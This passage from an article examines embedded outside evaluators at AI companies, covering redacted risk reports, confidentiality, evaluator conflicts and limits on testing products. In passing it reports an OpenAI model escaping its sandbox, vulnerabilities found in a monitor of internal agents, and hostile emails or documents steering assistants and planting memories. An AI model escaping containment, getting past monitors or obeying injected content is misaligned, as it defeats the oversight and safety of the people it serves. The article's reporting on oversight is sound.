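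METR could also compare the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but a reader could easily have assumed 1.3 instead of 1.97, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

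Anthropic also kept some control over what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result, but it shows that a company can prevent a finding by ending part of a review, without having to redact anything.

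### Confidentiality and trust

Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information should stay secret because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. An evaluator who can see this information can give the public reasoned conclusions without releasing the information itself. Reuters also reports a fear that people who have worked inside one company will take what they learned to a rival. The measures under discussion in October included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company adopted the second rule, it presumably applies to individuals and not to whole organisations.

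An observer in the room might prevent leaks, but Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work unobserved. Someone with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a risk. METR's report seems to have involved this kind of overlap.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to having experts judge AI risk in private. An auditor can verify a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to do it, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies also do not make standard claims about this that an expert could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

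The objection is strong for questions like the speed of AI research, but weaker for most faults in scaffolding. Two competent evaluators with the same records should agree on whether a filter ran, whether an audit log recorded a file, and whether the published prompt matches the one in use. Evaluators can also report such findings while revealing fewer secrets. For example, they could report that a log had omitted some entries, and when the company repaired it, without revealing anything about how the company trains its models.

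Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The Forum's letter asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts, and METR did both, but financial auditors must usually meet a stricter rule. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

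The last of these points is the most serious. A bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave, but AI companies give METR access voluntarily, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. A company cannot punish an unpaid evaluator by withholding payment, but it can still withhold access. Still, Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is a meaningful check. In November, METR contradicted part of Anthropic's risk report and told the public how much evidence Anthropic had removed. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) leaves open whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

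Deep access also does not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Microsoft, for example, had full access to Copilot but did not find EchoLeak. To produce evidence, an evaluator has to choose a test the company could fail, run it on the system in use, and record enough for someone else to repeat it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's comparison of the two risk reports was good evidence by this standard because anyone with both documents could repeat it, but its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration was an informed opinion.

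### Retrieval, connectors, memory and logs

None of these assignments is mainly about the products that customers use. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", and METR's first project at Anthropic was about the pace of research. An evaluator could complete any of them without learning what happens when ChatGPT reads a hostile document and saves a memory from it. The companies' published aims do not rule out investigating this. The Forum's letter goes further, proposing that embedded evaluators examine deployment and safeguard practices and any significant incident of real-world harm.

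But internal use also involves scaffolding. The OpenAI model that found a way out of its sandbox was doing work for OpenAI's own staff. For the first stage of its assessment, Apollo will receive monitoring systems and records of the behaviour they flagged. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

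A company's internal systems may be the easiest place to study scaffolding in full. Their logs mostly contain employees' work, so an evaluator can read them without opening customers' conversations. Working inside the company is also one of the few ways an outsider can examine a tool with no public interface, like the one hackers used at Binance.

With products, the letter's exemption for customers' sensitive data would not keep an evaluator from the code that assembles a prompt, the settings of a filter or the permissions of a connector. But it could limit access to retrieved emails, saved memories and logged prompts, which belong largely to customers.

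The exemption would hide the extent of a fault more than its existence. An evaluator could use a test mailbox to discover that a stranger's email influences Copilot's answers, or a test account to notice that the audit log had missed a file. Neither test would show whether an attacker had already exploited the fault against a real customer. An evaluator could also plant a false memory in their own account, but would need the company's help to find out how many users have one.

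Other businesses run many connectors. An evaluator working inside Anthropic might see which tools each connector declares and which changes Anthropic reviewed, but not what the operator's server does with a request or which second AI service receives it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and PromptArmor found that 37% of connectors had changed over a six-week period. A review of an assistant's connectors that lasted as long could be partly out of date by the time its report was redacted.

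The Forum's signatories describe embedded evaluators as a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. Transluce describes its own pilot in much the same way.
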